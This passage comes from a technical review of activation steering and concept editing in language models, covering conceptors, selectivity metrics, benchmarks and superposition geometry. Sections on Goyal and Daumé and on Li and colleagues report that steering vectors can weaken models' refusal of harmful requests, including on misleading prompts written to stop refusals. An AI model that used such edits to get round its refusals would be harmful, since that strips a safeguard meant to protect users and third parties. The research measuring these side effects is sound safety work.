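- **The effect of the vector.** Random controls and the competing-target test measure what a vector does, which doesn't depend on whether other vectors do the same.
- **The part that produces the effect.** If v and w have the same effect, then J(v − w) = 0, so they differ only by a vector in the null space. Their components perpendicular to the null space are identical.
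- **The evidence from activations.** A difference of means describes how two groups of texts differ inside the model. The vector v + n might produce the same output, but it would no longer describe that difference.

A component in the null space can still change the readouts of other concepts at the layer where researchers add it, so a probe there may detect a side effect that never appears in the model's text.

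### Concepts with more than one dimension

A concept may also need more than one direction. Positive reviews differ from each other as well as from negative ones, and a difference of means discards that variation. Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, keep it by using a conceptor, a matrix that acts as a soft filter on activations:

C = R(R + λI)⁻¹

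Here R is the average of xxᵀ over the activations x of the example texts, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a positive constant. The filter multiplies an activation's component along each eigenvector of R by r/(r + λ), where r is the mean squared component of the examples along that eigenvector. With λ = 1, this factor is 0.9 for r = 9 and 0.09 for r = 0.1. The filter therefore largely preserves components along the eigenvectors where the examples have large components and shrinks the others.

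For sentiment, they fitted the conceptor to positive and negative sentences together. In two Gemma models, its ten leading axes contained at least 95% of the squared length of the difference between the mean positive and mean negative activations. They conclude that a conceptor can achieve anything that adding a vector can. This doesn't follow, because a conceptor only rescales what is already in the activation, while steering adds the same vector whatever the activation contains. A conceptor fitted to both sentiments also can't steer toward just one of them. In a multiple-choice test on politics, the conceptor raised the probability of left-leaning answers from 0.64 to 0.80, which strengthened a preference the model already had.

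The extra axes may not belong to the concept, either. In one comparison, the Gemma conceptors were built from 200 training sentences, which could provide at most 200 dimensions, and they kept the equivalent of 196 to 198. They therefore preserved nearly everything that distinguished the sentences, including topic and wording.

Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry Of Conceptors In Neural-Activation Spaces*, separate the sources of these axes. If the two poles have equal weight and we subtract the overall mean first, then

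R = (average covariance within the poles) + ¼δδᵀ

where δ is the difference of means. If all positive sentences had the same activation, and all negative sentences did too, only the second term would remain and the conceptor would reduce to a single direction. All its other axes come from variation within the poles. Some of that variation does concern the concept. For sentiment and political leaning, axes fitted to sentences that expressed the concept did better than axes fitted to neutral sentences on the same topics, in all 40 settings.

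The same study suggests that some contrasts change direction with the topic. It tested political stance using tweets for and against five targets, leaving out one target at a time. Twenty axes fitted to the other four targets contained 30% to 74% of the squared length of the left-out target's contrast, depending on the model. If being for or against something had one direction regardless of the target, these figures should be close to 100%.

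Conceptors have shown a modest advantage as a steering method so far. The earlier conceptor study measured how often steered text from the smaller Gemma model scored higher on the target than unsteered text. With the conceptor, the steered text scored higher for 68% of prompts on sentiment, 53% on political leaning and 54% on depression. The better of two additive methods reached 56%, 50% and 50%. But neither additive method used the usual difference between the two poles. One added the mean of all the training sentences, and the other first subtracted the mean of random sentences from it.

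Concepts don't occupy separate regions of the space either. The ten leading axes for sentiment and the ten for political leaning overlapped by about 0.19, on a scale from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical). The overlap was 0.34 for sentiment and depression, and 0.50 for abortion and LGBTQ rights. Two random ten-dimensional subspaces of a 2,304-dimensional space, like that of the smaller Gemma model, would overlap by 10/2,304 on average, or about 0.004. Part of the excess must come from the uneven spread of activations, which raises the overlap between any two sets of sentences.

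#### Affine subspaces

Many concepts have no opposite pole but a large number of members, such as animals or countries. Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *MAXBENCH*, tested ways to represent six of these. One candidate is an affine subspace, the set of all points

p = b + Lq

where b is a fixed offset, the columns of L are a few perpendicular axes, and q contains the coordinates along them. It generalises a line or a plane and need not pass through the origin. For animals, b would be the average activation just before an animal word, and L would contain the main ways in which these activations differ from animal to animal.

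The test draws random points from the subspace and mixes each point p into the activations h while the model continues a neutral prompt, using h′ = (1 − α)h + αp. The strength α fades as the text goes on. If the representation is good, the text should mention animals and nothing unrelated, and different points should produce many kinds of animal, not only mammals. The test works for any shape one can draw points from, including curves.

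Across ten methods and four models, affine subspaces steered more reliably than single directions or subspaces through the origin, and they covered more of each concept. Most of this advantage came from the offset b, not the choice of axes, which weakens the case for many dimensions because b is itself a single vector. The way of steering may also contribute, because without an offset the random points used for steering lie around the origin, and mixing them in shrinks the activation towards a region where ordinary text may never put it. For days and years, which have a natural order, a curve through the average activations did about as well as the best methods. No method consistently did better than prompting the model.

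#### The cylindrical representation hypothesis

Steering along one vector often works on one prompt and fails on the next. Gao (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering*, attributes this to the overlap between concepts and proposes a different geometry around each activation, in which the concept changes mainly along a central axis. Only some sectors of the plane perpendicular to this axis help to activate the concept, and Gao calls these sectors sensitive. The concept appears more quickly when the steering vector has a component in a sensitive sector than when that component lies in another sector.

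Gao found this pattern for 100 concepts in Gemma-2B and LLaMA2-7B. Stronger perpendicular pushes made the target concept appear earlier, but the text also broke down earlier. Pushing along the axis alone gave the most stable text. According to the hypothesis, the axis predicts how strong the perpendicular effect will be but not which sectors are sensitive, because those depend on the mix of concepts in each prompt. This makes the hypothesis hard to refute with a single steering failure. A method that found the sensitive sector for a new prompt in advance would allow a much stronger test.

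The sensitive sectors can exist even though Venkatesh and Kurapath found that perpendicular vectors make almost no difference, because they drew their vectors at random and compared average scores over 100 prompts. A perpendicular vector that helps on some prompts and hinders on others could leave that average almost unchanged.

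## How is the selectivity of an edit measured, and how do current methods score?

Researchers measure an edit's selectivity in two ways. They use probes to check whether the edit has changed other concepts in the activation, and they test whether the model's answers have changed in unintended ways. The results can differ because later layers may not use a change that a probe detects, and the tests may not include the prompts on which the change matters. Both methods measure a property of the edit, unlike the control-task gap, which is a property of a probe.

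### Completeness, selectivity and reliability

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, gave definitions that work for almost any edit. Suppose the edit should change one property of a sentence, such as whether its subject is singular or plural. A validation probe, which has no part in making the edit, reads the activation before and after it and gives a probability for each value of the property. Canby and colleagues compare two sets of probabilities by their total variation distance:

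TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(z) − Q(z)|

For a property with two values, this is simply the change in the probability of either one.

If the edit should switch the property to a new value, the goal is a probability of 1 for that value. If it should remove the property, the goal is equal probabilities for all k values. The two versions of completeness are

completeness of a switch = 1 − TV(after, goal)

completeness of a removal = 1 − (k/(k − 1)) · TV(after, goal)

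The extra factor makes the second score run from 0 to 1 as well. For a property that the edit should leave alone,

selectivity = 1 − TV(after, before) / m

where m is the largest distance that any edit could have produced from that starting point. With several such properties, one averages their scores. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two:

reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

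Suppose an edit is meant to make the subject of "the boy with the keys" plural. After the edit, the validation probe for the subject gives "plural" a probability of 0.9, so completeness is 0.9. "Keys" should stay plural, but the probability of "plural" from its probe has dropped from 0.8 to 0.4. The largest possible change was 0.8, so selectivity is 1 − 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. Reliability is 2 × 0.9 × 0.5 / 1.4 = 0.64.

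The ordinary average would be 0.70, which isn't very different. The two averages differ much more for an edit that does nothing. Its selectivity is 1 and its completeness is close to 0, so the ordinary average is about 0.5, while reliability is close to 0.

The validation probes have to be independent of the edit. Some methods change an activation until a particular probe gives the desired output, so testing with that same probe would show success even if no other probe did. Canby and colleagues therefore trained the validation probes on 40% of their sentences and the probes used to make the edits on a different 40%, then tested on the remaining 20%.

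### The experiment on BERT

Canby and colleagues applied these definitions to BERT, a 2018 language model that fills in missing words. They used Wikipedia sentences with the verb removed, as in "the boy with the keys ___ the door". The target property was whether the subject was singular or plural, which determines whether the verb is "locks" or "lock". The only non-target property was whether the noun just before the gap was singular or plural.

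The comparison covers six methods of three kinds. INLP and RLACE remove the directions that linear probes use to read the property. AlterRep uses the same probes as INLP but pushes the activation to the other side of their boundaries. FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack use the gradient of a nonlinear probe to move the activation towards the desired value of the property. The scores below are for the final layer, with each method at the strength that gave it the highest reliability.

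| Method | Kind of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear switch | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Nonlinear switch | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Nonlinear switch | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Nonlinear switch | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Linear removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

The two removal methods rank highest on selectivity but lowest on reliability, because they hardly changed the validation probe's output. The nonlinear methods had the highest reliability in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep had the highest in layers 10 to 12, which suggests that BERT represents number less linearly in its earlier layers.

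The low completeness of the removal methods may partly result from how completeness is defined. About 70% of the subjects were singular, so a probe given an activation with no information about number might well output 70% singular and 30% plural. That is a distance of 0.2 from equal probabilities, which with k = 2 gives a completeness of only 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6. Canby and colleagues raise the related problem that English has no nouns without number, so the validation probes were never trained on activations that lacked it, and their outputs on such activations are hard to interpret. Switching "boy" to "boys" at least produces an activation that resembles ordinary ones.

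The scores above come from nonlinear validation probes. With linear probes, the removal methods scored higher on completeness, and both they and AlterRep scored lower on selectivity. The order of the methods at each layer stayed the same.

Canby and colleagues then had BERT predict the verb from the edited activation. Without an edit, 98.6% of its predictions were right, and at most strengths AlterRep made almost all of them wrong. In general, the more reliable edits had larger effects, which the researchers take as support for their measure. But they attribute this trend largely to completeness, so it is little evidence that the selectivity score is right. They also tested only one non-target property in a small model, while an edit to a current language model could disturb many concepts.

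### RAVEL's cause and isolation scores

A more direct approach is to edit the activation, let the model answer a question and score the answer. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, built a dataset of facts for this purpose. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with several attributes. For cities, these include country, language, continent and time zone. To test a direction or subspace that is supposed to represent a city's continent:

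1. Run the model on a sentence about Tokyo, and record the activation's component in the subspace.
2. Give the model the prompt "Paris is in the continent of", and swap in the component from Tokyo.
3. Check whether the model answers "Asia". The cause score is the share of such edits that succeed.
4. Make the same swap in prompts about other attributes, such as the language that people in Paris speak. The isolation score is the share of answers that stay correct for Paris.

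Cause corresponds to completeness and isolation to selectivity, except that both depend on the model's next word and not on a probe. The overall score is their ordinary average. Huang and colleagues tested eight methods on Llama2-7B, with either the entities or the prompts new to the method:

| How the method chooses what to swap | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 40.5% | 39.5% |
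| Main axes of variation | 39.5% | 39.1% |
| SAE directions | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Subspace used by a linear probe | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| Entries of the activation, trained to change the target | 52.2% | 49.8% |
| The same, also trained to preserve other attributes | 53.7% | 53.9% |
| Subspace trained to change the target | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| The same, also trained to preserve other attributes | 60.1% | 65.6% |

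An edit that did nothing would again score about 50%, so the SAE score of 48.6% is no better than leaving the model unchanged. The best method scores only 10 to 16 points above doing nothing. The harmonic mean would show this much more clearly. Methods that learned from examples of successful swaps did best, and including isolation in the training helped further.

Whether isolation is desirable also depends on the purpose of the edit. If Paris were in Japan, it would be in Asia, and its people would probably speak Japanese. A model that changed its answers about continent and language to match the new country would lose points for isolation, although its answers would be more consistent. RAVEL therefore measures whether an edit can change one stored fact without changing others, not whether the edited model's answers are consistent.

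#### SAEs on the same test

*SAEBench* (2025) includes a version of RAVEL, the editing test used in the earlier comparison of trained and random SAEs. Its scores are higher than in the original study, but it uses a different language model and a trained mask to select which SAE coefficients to swap. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports 0.698 for cause and 0.736 for isolation, using an SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The isolation score means that about one in four answers that should have stayed the same changed.

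The overall score can hide a trade-off between completeness (the cause score) and selectivity (the isolation score). Chanin ran the test five times on one SAE, changing only the random seed. The overall score averaged 0.706 with a standard deviation of 0.001, but the cause score had a standard deviation of 0.019. Because the overall score is the average of cause and isolation, it can only be that stable if isolation falls by nearly as much as cause rises. Chanin estimates that a difference between two single runs is reliable if it is at least 0.004 for the overall score or 0.075 for cause.

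Targeted probe perturbation (TPP), another measure in *SAEBench*, tests selectivity more directly. It trains a probe for each of several related classes, such as professions. It then removes the SAE coefficients that matter most to one probe and calculates how much more that probe's accuracy falls than the others'. TPP was one of two metrics that failed Chanin's checks. When the test removed 50 coefficients, the average score was 0.094, and two single runs had to differ by 0.083 for the difference to be meaningful. When it removed 500, SAEs scored worse the longer they trained. The other metric that failed, spurious correlation removal, measures how well removing SAE coefficients for an unwanted attribute, such as gender, corrects a biased probe for profession. Its scores also declined with training at the 500-coefficient setting.

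RAVEL had neither problem, but Chanin checked only the other two against known features, because RAVEL needs a real language model with real facts.

### General, control and robust specificity

Facts about cities have right answers, which makes side effects easy to count. For a behaviour such as refusing a request, researchers first have to decide what should stay the same. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, distinguish three things to preserve. They use the word "specificity" for what we call selectivity:

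- **General specificity:** the model still writes fluently and does as well as before on unrelated tasks, such as exam questions and mathematics.
- **Control specificity:** behaviour closely related to the target stays the same.
- **Robust specificity:** that related behaviour also stays the same when the inputs are unusual or designed to mislead.

Of the 12 earlier steering papers surveyed, eight tested general specificity, two tested at least some control specificity, and none tested robust specificity.

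Goyal and Daumé then tested all three on two tasks. The first was to reduce overrefusal, where a model declines harmless requests because they look dangerous, such as a question about making a realistic prop knife for a play. The steered model should answer these requests but still refuse harmful ones. The second task was to make the model rely on a supplied text even when it contradicts what the model learned in training. Without a text, the model should answer from memory as before.

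The experiments used four chat models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and five ways of computing a direction: a difference of means, a linear probe, a vector optimised to make the desired answers likely, a combination of the probe and the optimised vector, and an overrefusal direction with part of the genuine-refusal direction removed. The first four directions were added to the activations, and the fifth was ablated. The table gives the range of changes across all 20 combinations of model and method. Every measure runs from 0 to 1.

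| Measure | Reducing overrefusal | Relying on the supplied text |
|---|---|---|
| Target behaviour | +0.04 to +0.32 | +0.08 to +0.27 |
| General: exam questions | −0.29 to +0.03 | −0.27 to +0.07 |
| Control: related behaviour | −0.10 to +0.05 | −0.07 to +0.05 |
| Robust: related behaviour, misleading inputs | −0.30 to −0.05 | −0.25 to −0.10 |

The two largest losses on exam questions came from the optimised vector, and no other method lost more than 0.07. Control specificity was also mostly good. Robust specificity, which was measured on misleading inputs, fell in all 40 cases. For overrefusal, these inputs were harmful requests with added text meant to stop the model from refusing. For the other task, they were texts on the right topic that didn't answer the question, such as a sentence about the 1996 basketball champions for a question about 1994. The unsteered Qwen model answered 25% of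 these questions correctly, and one steering method reduced this to 1%.

These results make control specificity look much better than robust specificity, but part of that difference may come from the scale. Llama-3.1-8B started with a safety score of 0.97 on ordinary harmful requests and 0.55 on the misleading ones. Steering with the difference of means lowered these scores by 0.04 and 0.28, but the drops are much closer in log-odds, at 0.9 and 1.2. The same shift in log-odds changes few answers when the model almost always refuses, and many when it refuses about half the time. The scale can't explain the whole difference, because in the Qwen model the same method lowered the log-odds by 0.2 and 0.6. Still, a small loss of control specificity near the top of the scale is not good evidence that the underlying tendency is intact.

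Goyal and Daumé offer another explanation, based on a plot of the two main axes of variation. Misleading harmful requests lay closer to harmless requests than ordinary harmful ones did, so a vector that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests would also affect the misleading ones.

In the second task, the loss is less clearly a side effect. The edit made the model rely on supplied texts, and the robust test measured whether it relied on them too much, so we could equally describe the loss as the target behaviour extending to cases where it isn't wanted. The steered model is less useful either way, but we need a clear definition of the target to determine whether the edit was unselective or the target was too broad.

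### Side effects on refusal

An edit can affect refusal even if its target has no obvious connection to refusal. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six chat models with vectors for various personality traits and attitudes, and measured how often the models complied with harmful requests. Some vectors weakened refusal and others strengthened it, and the direction of the effect was hard to predict from the trait's meaning.

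The geometry was a better predictor of a steering vector's effect on refusal. Li and colleagues computed a direction for refusal and its cosine with each steering vector. In five of the six models, vectors that pointed away from the refusal direction weakened refusal and vectors that pointed towards it strengthened it, with absolute correlations of 0.92 to 0.95. A relation of this kind is expected when vectors overlap. The smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, showed no such relation. When Li and colleagues removed the part of a vector that lay along the refusal direction, its effect on refusal shrank, which suggests that the overlap helps cause the effect.

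A test of the trait itself would not detect any of these side effects, and neither would the usual checks of fluency and exam performance. An evaluation can detect them only if it includes refusal among the behaviours that should stay the same.

### Steering efficiency

Another approach avoids listing particular behaviours and measures how much the model's predictions change on unrelated prompts. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, defines

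steering efficiency = ΔP / KL

where ΔP is the gain in the probability of the target token on relevant prompts. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without steering, measured on 50 unrelated prompts. It is zero if the probabilities don't change, and it grows as they move apart.

This ratio depends heavily on which layer is steered. For sequences such as the months of the year, steering Gemma-2-2B at layer 24 of 26 had an efficiency of 1.31, while steering at the middle layer had no measurable effect on the target. Across concepts, efficiency was higher where applying the model's own output step to an intermediate layer gave the right answer.

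But an edit that barely works can also get a good ratio. The table shows Billa's results on Gemma-2-2B for four pairs of concepts, plus a column we calculated from those results.

| Concepts | ΔP | KL | ΔP / KL | ΔP / √KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammal or bird | 0.132 | 0.010 | 13.8 | 1.3 |
| Europe or Asia | 0.198 | 0.059 | 3.3 | 0.8 |
| Metal or wood | 0.167 | 0.062 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Even or odd | 0.006 | 0.002 | 3.4 | 0.1 |

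Steering towards "odd" raised its probability by less than one percentage point, but had a higher efficiency than steering between continents, which raised the target's probability by 20 points.

This happens because the two parts of the ratio grow at different rates. For a small push of strength α, ΔP grows in proportion to α, while the KL divergence grows in proportion to α² because it has its minimum at α = 0. The ratio is therefore proportional to 1/α, and halving a small push roughly doubles its efficiency. Billa's vectors differ greatly in length, and length correlates with KL at 0.96, so the ratio partly reflects how short each vector is. Dividing ΔP by the square root of KL removes this dependence for small pushes, and the even–odd vector then drops to the bottom of the table. One could also adjust the vectors until all have the same KL and compare the gains directly.

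KL on unrelated prompts measures only what Goyal and Daumé call general specificity. A vector for Europe could change every answer about Asian cities without changing the output on any of the 50 prompts.

### Cross-concept robustness in image models

Image models allow a cleaner test, because many image datasets have labels for many attributes and the network represents each image as a single activation. *SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) uses such a test to compare 16 ways of computing a concept direction. All its edits are ablations.

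Their measure of cross-concept robustness starts from how well the readout of a concept c separates images with c from images without it. They express this as an AUC, the probability that a random image with the concept has a higher readout than a random image without it, so guessing scores 0.5. Next, they ablate the direction of another concept j and measure the AUC for c again. They repeat this for every j and keep the worst case:

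robustness of c = minimum over j of (AUC after ablating j) / (AUC before)

A second measure, collateral damage, is the loss of accuracy on a separate task when they ablate a concept from images that don't contain it. For the CelebA dataset of faces, the separate task was telling men from women, and the concepts were 39 other attributes, such as smiling or baldness. These are averages over the 39 concepts for the image model DINOv2:

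| Direction | Highest cosine with another concept | Cross-concept robustness | Collateral damage (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | 0.17 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| Logistic probe | 0.30 | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| Difference of means | 0.82 | 0.82 | 15.3 |
| SAE-AurA | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.01 |

The support vector machine, a linear classifier that leaves the widest possible margin between two groups, did well on everything. The difference of means did badly, probably because attributes such as baldness are much more common in one sex, so the vector for the attribute includes a good deal of gender.

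SAE-AurA has the lowest robustness in the table and also the least collateral damage. It weights each SAE coefficient by how well that coefficient alone separates the two groups, and then turns the weights back into a direction. The highest cosine between each concept's direction and any other averages 1.00, so practically every concept has almost the same direction as another. Ablating one of these directions sets the readouts for both concepts to nearly zero and leaves an AUC of about 0.5. The AUC before ablation averaged 0.81, and 0.5/0.81 = 0.62, which is the robustness in the table. These vectors therefore don't distinguish the concepts, but the direction they share happens to matter little for telling men from women. Low collateral damage on one task is therefore not enough to show that an edit is selective. The damage would also be zero for an edit that did nothing, and CelebA has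 no matched pairs of images from which to measure how much of the concept the ablation removed.

To make such pairs, Zaigrajew and colleagues took ordinary photographs and added a watermark that misleads the classifier. They then ablated the watermark's direction and measured the share of the lost accuracy that remained missing, where 0 is a full repair and 1 is no repair. With the image model SigLIP, the ranking of the two methods reversed. The difference of means left 0.11 of the loss on one watermark and 0.19 on another, while the support vector machine left 0.39 and 0.69. The two sets of photographs were identical apart from the watermark, so subtracting their means cancelled everything else. Bald and other faces differ in other ways too, so subtracting their means doesn't do this. For blurred and noisy photographs, every method repaired less than a fifth of the loss.

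### How the choice of measure can reverse a verdict

An edit's isolation score may depend more on which non-target concepts are tested than on anything else. Huang and colleagues found that methods could separate a city's language from its continent, but none could separate language from country, or latitude from longitude. *MIB* (2025), a later benchmark, repeated the test on Gemma-2-2B, and all five of its methods did worse on country than on continent or language. Suppose an edit to a city's language also changes its country 80% of the time and its continent 5% of the time. Its isolation is 0.95 if only continent is tested, 0.20 if only country is tested, and about 0.58 if both are. A long list of unrelated concepts can therefore make almost any edit look selective. The competing-target test described earlier avoids this by choosing a non-target as close to the target as possible.

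The strength of an edit can also change how selective it appears. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, from pirate speech to narcissism, at strengths from 1 to 20. On average, the behaviour became more pronounced up to a moderate strength and then faded, while coherence and relevance kept falling as strength increased. The same method can therefore look selective at strength 2 and destructive at strength 10. Across all trials, steered answers scored 44 out of 100 for relevance, compared with 79 and 82 for two models that followed a written instruction instead. This average depends on how many trials used a strength that nobody would choose in practice.

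Weak edits can mislead in the other direction. In the competing-target test, the optimistic and pessimistic vectors were clearly distinct in all three models only at twice their natural length. Canby and colleagues test each method at the strength that maximises its reliability, which is fair but still compares methods at different levels of completeness. To learn which method does less damage for the same result, we have to adjust the strengths until completeness is equal and then compare selectivity.

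Finally, a validation probe can indicate a side effect that never happened. In the BERT sentences, the subject was plural 44% of the time when the noun before the gap was plural, but 24% of the time when that noun was singular. A probe trained to detect whether the noun before the gap is plural can therefore rely partly on the subject. Its output would then change after a perfect edit to the subject, and we would conclude that the edit was unselective. To prevent this, Canby and colleagues chose the training sentences for their validation probes so that whether one noun was plural was independent of whether the other was. They left the correlation in the training data for the edits, because researchers often can't remove it when they compute a direction for real use.

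Suppose the politeness and formality directions are perpendicular, but we train a formality probe on texts in which the polite ones are mostly formal. The probe might learn to add 0.3 times the politeness readout to the formality readout. If we then steer by 5 along the politeness direction, the probe's formality score rises by 1.5. The edit hasn't changed formality, so the whole increase is error, yet it is as large as the increase in the opening example, where the two directions did overlap.

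## What limits does geometry set on selective edits?

Superposition makes some overlap between directions unavoidable, so editing one concept, such as politeness in the opening example, also affects others. A short calculation gives the minimum average overlap, and random directions already come close to it. A better arrangement of the directions can therefore reduce the total only slightly, but it can change which concepts overlap. This matters because a model uses only a few of its concepts at a time.

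### The Welch bound

Take d unit vectors f₁, …, f_d in m dimensions, with d larger than m. The Gram matrix G contains all their dot products, so its diagonal entries are 1 and its other entries are the cosines between different vectors. The Welch bound, which dates from 1974, follows in four steps:

1. The diagonal entries of G add up to d, and so do its eigenvalues.
2. At most m of the eigenvalues are nonzero, because the vectors have only m dimensions.
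3. The sum of the squared eigenvalues is smallest when these m are all equal to d/m, so it is at least m(d/m)² = d²/m.
4. The squared entries of G have the same sum. Subtracting d for the diagonal leaves at least d²/m − d for the d(d − 1) other entries.

Dividing by the number of those entries gives

mean squared cosine ≥ (d/m − 1) / (d − 1)

In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) add that a set of directions reaches this minimum exactly when it covers every axis of the space equally.

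For a dictionary of 65,536 features in Gemma 2 2B, where m = 2,304, the bound is 27.4/65,535, or 0.00042. This corresponds to a typical cosine of 0.0205. Random directions have a typical cosine of 1/√2,304, or 0.0208, so the best possible packing lowers the typical cosine by less than 2%.

The same numbers tell us how far an edit spills over. If we steer by α along one feature, the readout of every other feature changes by α times its cosine with the first. Squaring these changes and adding them up over the other 65,535 features gives, on average over the choice of feature, at least

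(d/m − 1)α² = 27.4α²

Summed over the other readouts, the squared spill-over is at least 27 times the squared edit, and 28.4 times for random directions. A typical readout changes by only 2% of the edit.

### Where the spill-over goes

The bound limits the average total change to other features, but not how that change is distributed among them. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) gives the extreme example of a dictionary that repeats the same set of perpendicular directions many times. With 28 copies of 2,304 directions, an edit to one feature changes its 27 duplicates by the full amount and leaves the other 64,484 features alone. The total squared change to other features is 27 times the squared edit, the minimum for a dictionary of that size. A low average overlap therefore does not guarantee that features can be edited selectively.

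The bound also allows a particular concept to have a direction perpendicular to all the others. Suppose 100 important concepts each had their own dimension. The other 65,436 would have to share the remaining 2,204 dimensions, and their minimum spill-over would rise only from 27.4 to 28.7 times the squared edit. Geometry therefore allows isolated edits for a short list of concepts with little extra spill-over among the rest, and rules them out only for all concepts at once. As we saw earlier, toy networks can give their most important features separate dimensions, but that doesn't show whether language models do the same for the concepts researchers want to edit.

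Arranging the directions carefully, rather than at random, could also reduce the worst overlaps. With random directions, the largest cosine among the roughly two billion pairs in a dictionary of this size would be about 0.13. The Welch bound only rules out a largest cosine below 0.0205, though an arrangement that reaches that minimum may not exist.

### Can a better readout avoid the spill-over?

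So far we have read each feature i along its own direction fᵢ. A model could instead read it along another vector gᵢ, chosen to filter out neighbouring features. Borobia and colleagues prove that this doesn't lower the minimum for any linear readout that reads its own feature at full strength (gᵢ·fᵢ = 1).

Shi and colleagues show that choosing the readouts freely reduces the mean squared error by a factor of d/m, which is 28 here, if all features vary independently and by the same amount and the directions cover the space equally. This is consistent with the previous result because these readouts also shrink the feature they measure to 1/28 of its true size, so the squared interference is still 27.4 times the squared signal. The error per feature falls from 27.4 times the feature's variance to 0.96 times, which is only slightly better than always reporting the feature's average, where the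 error equals the variance. If all 65,536 features varied at once, linear readouts would be almost useless however we arranged the directions.

The feature directions in trained dictionaries overlap slightly more than they have to. Borobia and colleagues examined 40 released matrices of feature directions, 24 from sparse autoencoders and 16 from layers of a language model. For each matrix, they calculated the least squared interference that any full-strength linear readout could achieve and divided it by the theoretical minimum. The released matrices scored between 1.0055 and 1.2018, while random dictionaries of the same shapes scored between 1.0000 and 1.0005. Because random dictionaries score so close to 1, a score near 1 is not evidence that training has found an efficient arrangement.

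The excess seems to come from what the model has learned. In the single pair of models compared, SAEs trained by the same recipe on a randomly initialised copy scored only 1.0038 to 1.0065, below the SAEs from the trained model at all ten layers. The excess would make sense if related concepts share content, as warmth and empathy seem to, because their directions would then bunch together and cover the space less evenly.

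### Why few active concepts make a difference

Interference stays low when features are rarely active, and a nonlinear readout can reduce it further. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with three directions in a plane, each at 120 degrees to the others, so the cosine between any two is −0.5. If only the first feature is active, with a positive value t, the three readouts are t, −t/2 and −t/2. A rectifier, which replaces negative numbers with zero, recovers the correct values exactly. If all three features are equally active, the directions cancel and the activation is zero, so no readout can distinguish this case from one where no feature is active.

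In the same example, steering by t along the second direction has exactly the intended effect if no feature is active, because the rectified readouts become 0, t and 0. If the first feature is already active with value t, the same edit gives t/2, t/2 and 0, so it has half the intended effect on the second feature and also halves the first. The directions are the same in both cases, so we can't predict how selective an edit will be from their cosines alone.

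A readout also needs more dimensions when more features are active at once. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng proved that a single linear readout can be accurate for every combination of k active features only if the number of dimensions grows nearly in proportion to k² times the logarithm of the total number of features, a result restated in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026). Under suitable conditions, a nonlinear method that searches for the sparsest explanation needs only about k log(d/k) dimensions, where d is the total number of features. Doubling the number of active features roughly quadruples the dimensions a linear readout needs, but only about doubles the dimensions the nonlinear method needs.

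### A theorem about isolated edits

These results concern readouts, but we want to know whether the model's output changes as intended. *Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) relates readouts to outputs through the coherence of the dictionary, μ, which it defines as the mean squared cosine between different directions. This is the quantity in the Welch bound, whereas other work often uses "coherence" for the largest cosine.

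Their model of an edit has these parts:

- **Concept values.** The vector Z contains the value of each of the d concepts, and the activation is X = DZ, where the columns of D are the unit directions f₁, …, f_d.
- **The ideal output.** A matrix A converts the concept values into scores AZ for the possible next tokens, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.
- **The model's output.** The model sees only X, so it estimates each concept by a dot product with that concept's direction. Its estimates are DᵀX = GZ, and its scores are AGZ.
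- **The edit.** Concept j rises by δ while the other concepts stay the same. This gives ideal probabilities Y and model probabilities Ŷ.

The theorem bounds the expected squared distance between Y and Ŷ, averaged over the choice of j:

average of E‖Y − Ŷ‖² ≤ ½‖A‖² E‖(G − I)Z‖² + ½‖A‖² δ²(d − 1)μ

Here ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A can lengthen a vector, and I is the identity matrix. The first term comes from interference present before the edit. The second comes from the edit itself and contains the same total spill-over as before, since (d − 1)μ is at least 27.4 for our dictionary. If the directions were all perpendicular, G would equal I, both terms would be zero, and every edit would be isolated.

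Both terms depend on coherence. Suppose that K randomly chosen concepts are active and that their values are independent, with mean 0 and variance σ². The bound then becomes

½‖A‖²(d − 1)μ(Kσ² + δ²)

With 20 active concepts and δ = σ, interference already present before the edit accounts for 20/21 of the quantity in the theorem. The theorem therefore measures how far the edited model is from an ideal one, not how much damage the edit did.

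For large dictionaries, the bound is also too loose to guarantee much. The squared distance between two lists of probabilities never exceeds 2, so a bound of 2 or more guarantees nothing. With 65,536 features in 2,304 dimensions, the edit term alone reaches 2 when ‖A‖δ = 0.38. The ideal edit moves the list of scores a distance of at most ‖A‖δ, so the theorem can guarantee something only for edits that change the odds between any two tokens by a factor of less than about 1.7. Replacing one name with another normally takes a much larger change in the odds.

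The assumption of a linear readout matters just as much. Under this assumption, every small shift in a readout directly changes the scores, but a real model can suppress small shifts, as the activation plateaus measured by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim suggest. The theorem also gives only an upper bound on the gap, so low coherence keeps the gap small under the theorem's assumptions, but high coherence doesn't necessarily make it large.

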